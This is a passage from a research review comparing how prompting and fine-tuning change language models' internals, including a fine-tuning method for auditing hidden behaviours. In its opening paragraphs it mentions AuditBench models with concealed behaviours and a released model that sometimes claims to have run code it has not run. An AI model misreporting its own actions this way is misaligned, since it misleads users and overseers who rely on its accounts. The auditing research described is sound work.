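An inspector who suspects a particular behavior can also test for it by training the model a little more. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, fine-tune a small, random share of the weights on examples that openly show the suspected behavior. A model that already has the behavior, but shows it only in rare circumstances, should pick it up faster than one that doesn't. The test distinguished seven AuditBench models from Qwen3-14B, the model they came from, even though the examples were only related to the hidden behaviors.

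The method also worked on a released model that nobody had altered for the purpose. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run, but only a large automated search had found prompts that trigger this. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the adapter's weights on examples of such claims, the model reached 64% of the score it got when they trained all the weights. The figure was zero for lashing out in anger and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviors the search had not found in this model. They did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. The method also can't suggest behaviors that the inspector hasn't thought of, and thinking of them is the hardest part of auditing a model whose training data she doesn't have.

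### Whether fine-tuning builds new circuits

The methods above reveal what a model has learned, but little about how it computes its answers. If fine-tuning mostly reuses existing circuits, an inspector who understands the original model will find the adapted one easier to understand. Much of the earlier research reviewed by Minder and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning adjusts and strengthens existing circuits more than it creates new ones. Consistent with this, the heads that Gao and Gao traced for labelled examples kept their role through instruction tuning.

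The change can still be spread widely. In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) trained adapters on a model with half a billion weights, changing only the attention heads' query, key and value matrices. They then intervened on one block at a time and measured how much the adapted model's prediction changed. MLPs accounted for 58.4% of the total effect, even though training had not altered them, because they process the output of the altered heads. Inspecting only the parts whose weights had changed would therefore miss more than half of the measured effect.

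They also ranked the 24 layers by importance for each of four training sets and compared the seven highest-ranked layers from each. On average, two lists shared 39.5% of the layers that appeared in either, and only the model's first three layers were on all four lists. Where one adapter acts therefore does not reliably show where another will act, even in the same model.

Reuse is also limited when a task is new to the model. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) report that the neurons that seem responsible for such a task before fine-tuning differ drastically from those that carry it out afterwards. They were studying how to choose which weights to train, and they found that basing the choice on the original model's circuits could interfere with learning. An inspector faces the same difficulty, because the original model can't do the task and so has no circuit for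 it that she could have studied in advance. She has to trace the fine-tuned model from scratch.

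## Prompting and fine-tuning compared on the same tasks

A model with examples in its prompt and a copy trained on those examples may be about equally accurate. Skianis and Likas found that prompted and edited copies of a small model even agreed on most individual answers. But the copies may still reach their answers in different ways, and one may be easier to inspect than the other. Several groups have therefore compared the activations and circuits of prompted and trained copies, and the rules they learn.

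### Subjects and answers in the activations

In an early comparison, *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) tested six models with 7 to 70 billion weights on 9,181 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. They gave one copy of each model five demonstrations in its prompt, and trained a LoRA adapter on another copy until it was about as accurate. They recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt in every layer, then clustered these activations without using any information about the questions.

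To see what the clusters represented, the paper compared them with the subjects and with the answer letters. The score is 0 when the match is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In the early layers of Llama-3-8B, the match with subjects reached 0.82 with five demonstrations and stayed below 0.27 without any. In one layer, 75 of the 77 clusters drew more than 80% of their questions from a single subject. The fine-tuned copy still had large clusters that mixed many subjects. In the later layers, its clusters matched the answer letters better, scoring about 0.25 compared with less than 0.05 for the prompted copy.

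Doimo and colleagues call the prompted model's early layers interpretable, and an inspector could read a question's subject from them. But the prompt may have made this easy. MMLU supplies five demonstrations per subject, and a five-demonstration prompt normally takes them all from the question's subject. Six chemistry questions in a row would make "chemistry" easy to detect whether or not the model used the subject to find its answer. The inspector can also get the subject by reading the question, and the answer letter by waiting for the output. Finding clusters for subjects and answer letters doesn't show her how the model got from the subject to the answer.

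The contrast in the later layers was also much smaller in the most accurate model. In Llama-3-70B, the match with answer letters was 0.35 to 0.40 with demonstrations and about 0.45 after fine-tuning. The contrast may be even smaller in current models, which are far more capable.

### Hidden patterns and new circuits

Yin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, gave models problems with a shortcut that nobody pointed out to them. In the arithmetic problems, one bracket always came to zero, so the model could ignore whatever it multiplied:

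(2 + 3) + (4 − 4) × (7 − 1 + 6) = 5

The other tasks were predicting the output of a program in which one function didn't affect the output, finding whether a list of connections linked two cities, and evaluating true-or-false expressions in which one term determined the result. The seven models had 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Each was given up to 32 demonstrations in its prompt or was trained on 1,600 examples.

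Prompting gave higher accuracy on the code, city and true-or-false tasks in every model. In arithmetic, fine-tuning was more accurate in four of the seven models, by 21 to 40 points. Yin and colleagues call this a slight advantage and conclude that prompting is much better at finding hidden patterns, but their arithmetic results contradict that conclusion. They also trained each model for only one pass through the examples. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, list this study among those that favored prompting by training too little. Yin and colleagues report that accuracy had levelled off by the end of the pass, but they were steadily lowering the learning rate, which tends to flatten accuracy anyway.

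In their second experiment, which bears more directly on inspection, Yin and colleagues used activation patching to rank the attention heads of GPT-Neo-1.3B by their effect on its arithmetic answers. One of the top six heads was new after fine-tuning, compared with five when the prompt contained 32 demonstrations with the shortcut. (The paper counts six, but one of them was already in the original model's top six.) Demonstrations without the shortcut brought in only two new heads, so the longer prompt does not explain the whole change.

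If this were generally true, it would count against the claim that prompting is more transparent. An inspector who had mapped the original model's circuit could reuse most of that map for the fine-tuned copy but would need a new one for the prompted model. The evidence is thin because it comes from the top of one ranking in a small, old model. Yin and colleagues also didn't repeat the test on a model in which fine-tuning did better than prompting at arithmetic, so they can't show that the change in heads explains which method does better. Chen, Zhu and Wang, by contrast, found that fine-tuning on a task new to the model drastically changed the responsible neurons.

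### The same number pairs by both methods

Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, compared the two methods under much more closely matched conditions. Each of their examples is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99 with a label, "Baz" or "Rud". When the pairs are plotted on a grid, a straight line separates the two labels, at an angle the experimenters choose. With a diagonal line, for instance, the label depends on which number is larger. They used both methods to train Llama-3-8B on the same examples in the same order, up to 200 for each label, then tested it on all 10,000 possible pairs.

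The two copies learned at similar speeds and reached similar accuracy, but they generalized differently. With few examples, the prompted copy tended to reuse a demonstration's label for any pair that shared a number with it. It also leaned towards comparing the two numbers, which is equivalent to using the diagonal as the dividing line. It therefore behaved as though a 30-degree line were steeper and a 60-degree line shallower. The fine-tuned copy also learned some angles more easily than others, but it had less bias towards the diagonal.

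An inspector could have read every pair in the prompt without noticing this. Confavreux and colleagues found it because they could test the whole grid, which nobody can do with sentences.

#### Alternating labels

The order of the labels had a much larger effect. When the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, the prompted copy gave every query the next label in the alternation regardless of the numbers, even if the prompt had given the same pair the other label. This happened with all ten sets of examples. The effect was weaker or undetectable when the pattern of labels was longer, such as one that repeated only after eight examples.

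A person could easily write such a prompt by accident, since alternating the labels looks like a careful way to balance them. Suppose the twelve lines of the foo/bar prompt alternated, starting with "bar" for the broken heating. The last label would be "foo" and the next in turn would be "bar", so the model could label the damp room correctly without using the sentence. If the inspector deleted the last line, the next label would be "foo", and she might wrongly conclude that the content of that line had mattered. Confavreux and colleagues did not test sentences, so a prompt of twelve sentences may be less vulnerable than a long list of numbers. Changing the query is a better check than deleting a line, because a model that only continues the alternation will give the same label to a pleasant sentence.

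#### Collapsed and varied activations

Confavreux and colleagues compared the two copies by measuring how similar the last token's activations were across the 10,000 pairs. The early layers of the two copies looked alike. By the middle layers, the fine-tuned copy's activations had collapsed into two groups, one for each label, that pointed in opposite directions. The prompted copy's activations continued to vary with the input in every layer.

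The collapse deepened with further training even after accuracy stopped improving. It also occurred when the experimenters froze the matrix that turns the final activation into token probabilities. LoRA made the collapse milder, but the LoRA model still resembled the fully fine-tuned model much more than the prompted one. Qwen3-8B showed the same contrast.

In the prompted copy, pairs that were among the demonstrations also produced activations noticeably similar to one another, whatever their labels. A query that repeats a demonstration may therefore leave a recognizable trace, which could help an inspector tell an answer the model looked up from one it worked out. Confavreux and colleagues did not test this use.

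### Which activations are easier to read

The collapsed activations are easier to inspect if the goal is only to predict which label the model will give, because the inspector needs to check just one direction from the middle layers on. That could be enough for a monitor that has to stop certain answers before the model gives them.

She has less to work with when she tries to find out why the model chose the label. If a fine-tuned foo/bar model had collapsed in this way, it would represent both a dreadful meal and a broken heating system as "bar", and its activations would show little about whether food had played a part. In the prompted copy she might still find information about food, but an activation can hold information that has no effect on the output. She would have to change that information and see whether the label changed.

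A researcher can run the same test on the fine-tuned copy if she starts in the early layers, where activations still vary with the input, and follows the information forward until it disappears. This loss of information may even help her narrow down where the model determines the label.

The measurements may also exaggerate how much information the fine-tuned copy loses. Two activations that point in almost the same direction can still differ in a small way that a trained classifier could detect. Confavreux and colleagues did not check how much of the input such a classifier could recover. They looked only at the last token and did not alter the activations to test whether the collapse causes the differences in behavior.

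### Confidence as a clue

In the number task, the fine-tuned copy was more confident than the prompted one at similar accuracy. Confidence is useful to an inspector, who can check the least confident answers first, only if it matches how often the model is right. The usual measure of this match is the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident and right 60% of the time has a gap of 0.3.

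Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), in *IA2*, measured calibration for prompting and fine-tuning on the same few examples. With four examples of sentences about finance, Qwen3-4B was 64% accurate when prompted and 67% accurate after LoRA training, but its calibration error was 0.12 when prompted and 0.31 after training. On news topics, the error was 0.13 when prompted and 0.52 after training, but on one set of science questions it was 0.07 for both methods. Four examples are very few for fine-tuning, so overconfidence is likely.

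They also compared activations in Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 models. Prompting and fine-tuning produced poorly aligned activations, especially in the middle layers. The activations matched better near the input and near the output, where both copies of the model have to produce similar answers.

Mishra and colleagues then reduced this difference by adding a step before ordinary fine-tuning, in which they trained the adapter to reproduce, without demonstrations, the attention outputs that the model had with them. On film reviews with four examples, accuracy rose from 65% with ordinary fine-tuning alone to 90%, and calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.06. The model's activations were also much closer to the prompted model's than after ordinary fine-tuning alone. So some of the difference between prompting and fine-tuning depends on what the model is trained to match. Tools designed for prompted models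 might work better on a model trained this way, though similar activations alone don't guarantee it.

### Splitting an adaptation into shared and specific parts

An inspector would have much less to examine if an adaptation did the same thing to every query, because she could study that one change and apply what she learned to every answer. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tested how close prompting and fine-tuning each come to this.

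Let F(x) be the activation difference at a given layer for an input x. For a prompted model, that is the activation with the demonstrations before x minus the activation for x alone. The researchers split it in two:

F(x) = F̄ + F̃(x)

The shared part, F̄, is the average of F(x) over many inputs, so it is the same vector for all of them. F̃(x) is what remains of F(x) after subtracting F̄. Gröger and colleagues call it the input-specific part, and it averages to zero over all inputs.

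#### A two-dimensional example

Suppose activations have only two numbers. The first makes the model answer with a label instead of ordinary text. The second chooses the label, "foo" if it is positive and "bar" if it is negative. An adaptation changes the activations for two queries as follows:

| Query | Original | Adapted | Change | Shared part | Specific part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
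| The room smelled of damp | (0, −2) | (4, −3) | (4, −1) | (4, 0) | (0, −1) |
| The picnic was lovely | (0, 2) | (4, 3) | (4, 1) | (4, 0) | (0, 1) |

Adding only the shared part to the original activations gives (4, −2) and (4, 2). The model still labels both sentences correctly, because the original activations already separated pleasant from unpleasant and the shared part is enough to make the model answer in labels. Adding only the specific part gives (0, −3) and (0, 3), which separates the two sentences more strongly, but the model continues to write ordinary text.

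The size of the shared part is its squared length divided by the average squared length of the whole change. Here it is 16/17, or 94%. If the changes had been (1, −2) and (1, 2), it would have been 1/5, or 20%.

The size of each part alone does not show how much it matters for the answer. If both original activations had been (0, 0), the shared part would still make up 94% of the changes, but adding only that part would give (4, 0) for both sentences, leaving the model no basis for choosing a label. Gröger and colleagues therefore also ran the models with one part missing.

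#### What LoRA does to every input

Researchers trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on 18 models, with roughly half a billion to 27 billion weights, for 17 tasks, including news classification, exam questions and common-sense reasoning. The part of the activation difference shared across inputs made up 83% of its squared length. The difference for a single input pointed in nearly the same direction as the shared part, with an average cosine of 0.91. That figure is less striking given that an untrained adapter with random weights scored 0.84.

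The interventions provide better evidence. At each weight matrix, LoRA adds ΔW z(x) to the output, where z(x) is the vector the matrix receives. Gröger and colleagues replaced z(x) with its average over other inputs, so the adapter added the same vector whatever the input was. The models kept 85% of the accuracy they gained from the adapter.

When the researchers instead removed this constant vector, the models kept 61% of the gain, and two other ways of removing it left 75% and 84%. So the vector is enough to produce most of the gain, but the adapter can also produce much of the gain without it. An inspector who understood the vector would know one sufficient cause of the improvement, but could not assume that every answer depended on it.

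They also trained the constant directly, using only one vector per layer, which they called a shift adapter. Its average accuracy on the 17 tasks was 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA, 71.8% for full fine-tuning and 62.0% for the original models. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, the shift adapter has about 40,000 trainable numbers, while the LoRA adapter has 9.2 million. Since it adds the same vectors to every input, any difference between two answers comes from the original model's processing. It is a practical option for a developer who wants a fine-tuned model that is easier to study.

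The constant part of a LoRA adapter captures less of the gain from fine-tuning when the model has to learn something new. Gröger and colleagues tested this with invented lookup tables, in which each key has an arbitrary answer that the model can't already know. The constant part kept 76% of the gain with 100 entries but only 14% with 500, so most of the larger table must have been in the part that varies with the input. Someone inspecting the model therefore can't expect one vector to summarize fine-tuning that adds many new facts.

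#### Demonstrations and LoRA on four tasks

For prompting, they used four of the tasks and all 18 models. They put four demonstrations in front of each query and averaged the resulting activation difference over 300 other queries. They then removed the demonstrations and added this average to the activations for the query alone, after choosing its strength on separate data. The table shows how much of each method's own gain its shared part kept:

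| Task | Demonstrations | LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News topics (AG News) | 50% | 94% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 47% | 96% |
| Science questions (OpenBookQA) | 20% | 78% |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | gain too small | 66% |
| All four | 42% | 83% |

The uncertainty ranges for the overall figures, 26% to 58% and 75% to 89%, do not overlap. A random vector of the same length as the shared part of the demonstrations made the models perform worse than they did with no demonstrations, so the direction of the shared part matters.

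The comparison is unequal because the LoRA adapters trained on far more than four examples. The median gain from prompting was also only 3.3 percentage points, and a fraction of such a small gain is unreliable. For example, the shared part of the demonstrations appeared to keep 113% of the gain in Qwen2.5-0.5B and −25% in Qwen3.6-27B. Using sixteen demonstrations instead of four gave nearly the same overall figure, 41%, which makes the number of demonstrations a less likely explanation for the gap, though sixteen is still few.

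The two tests also differ in that the researchers kept a constant vector at every adapted weight matrix for LoRA, but added only one vector per layer for demonstrations, measured at the last token and applied at every position. This substitute for demonstrations is cruder, which could explain some of the gap.

The objection about small gains does not apply to simple text operations, such as copying the input or returning its last word. On these tasks, four demonstrations raised the average score by 60 points, and LoRA, trained on 160 examples, raised it by 94. The shared part kept 46% of the gain from demonstrations and 89% of the gain from LoRA. The gap was smaller for traits such as answering in French or talking like a pirate, with 64% kept for demonstrations and 87% for LoRA, and the uncertainty ranges for these traits overlap.

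So demonstrations probably do rely more on changes that differ from query to query. This agrees with the circuit Gao and Gao traced, in which attention heads compare the query with each demonstration before copying a label. It also agrees with Kwon and colleagues' finding that task vectors work better when computed separately for each query.

A prompt is easier to read than a LoRA update, but its effect inside the model is harder to summarize. With LoRA, an inspector could learn a good deal from one average activation difference, which may partly explain why methods that average over unrelated texts can reveal the subject of narrow fine-tuning. With demonstrations, she would have to measure the effect again for the query she cares about. In both cases, she would still need to understand how the original model turns the changed activation into an answer.

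She also can't assume that a direction found in one copy will mean anything in the other. The vectors that LoRA's shared part adds were almost exactly perpendicular to the shared part of the demonstrations. The full activation differences also started out perpendicular but became more alike with depth, reaching a median cosine of 0.74 in the last tenth of the layers. Like the better match that Mishra and colleagues found near the output, this suggests that the two methods reach similar final activations through different intermediate activations.

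### Learning an invented language

The tasks so far use words, numbers or facts from the model's original training data, which affects what it learns from the examples. Ghosh and colleagues largely avoided this by inventing languages. Each language is a set of rules, each with a fixed probability, that generates strings of tokens such as digits. Any string either follows the rules or breaks them. The team gave 18 models of 0.5 to 13 billion weights the same strings, either in the prompt or through full fine-tuning.

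They then compared the probabilities each model assigned to new valid strings and to strings one edit away from valid. A score of 0.5 means the probabilities did not distinguish the two kinds of string, and 1 means they always did. After training on about 512 strings, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the average for a model family ranged from 0.59 for Llama-3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. With equal numbers of examples, fine-tuning did better in most models, though a few prompted models came close. When the researchers changed some of the rules after the model had learned the language, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only with the smallest change.

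Prompted models were much more sensitive than fine-tuned models to the choice of tokens. Replacing a language's digits with letters or rare tokens does not change its rules, and a person comparing the examples could see this. Yet prompted models did worst with tokens that were rare in their original training. An inspector who worked out the rules from the examples would therefore know more about what a fine-tuned model had learned than about what a prompted model had learned, provided that the fine-tuned model had trained on enough examples.

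Ghosh and colleagues also checked whether the same strings were easy or hard for both methods by comparing the prompted and fine-tuned models' losses on each test string. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. They conclude that the methods learn in more similar ways at first and diverge as the models learn the language better. That may be right, but the correlation could also fall because both models have learned the rules and the small remaining differences in loss are mostly noise. Either way, an inspector should not use a prompted copy to predict which inputs will be hard for a well-trained copy.

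### Explaining individual answers

These comparisons measured accuracy, confidence, the arrangement of activations, the importance of attention heads and the effects of removing part of an adaptation. Such results can suggest where an explanation might be easier to find, but none of the comparisons tested how well a person or a tool could explain an individual answer, or predict the answer to a new query, under each method.

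Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, came closest to this comparison, because they scored explanations under both methods. To measure whether a model's written reasoning was faithful, they gave the model its own reasoning one step at a time and recorded how the probability of its final answer changed. If the answer was just as probable before the model saw any steps, the reasoning probably did not guide it. They then tried to make the reasoning more faithful by using high-scoring examples, either as demonstrations in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. Both methods brought marginal improvements that did not carry over reliably to other sets of questions. These results show that neither method is an easy way to get faithful explanations, but not which one leaves a model whose ordinary answers are easier to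 explain.

Audits of fine-tuned models usually have a different goal from explaining or predicting individual answers. For example, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tests whether an agent using the Activation Difference Lens can infer what the fine-tuning was for. A correct answer may still leave a particular output unexplained. No newer study seems to have compared prompting and fine-tuning on how well individual answers can be explained or predicted, though research that asks models to state the rules they have learned may include a similar comparison.
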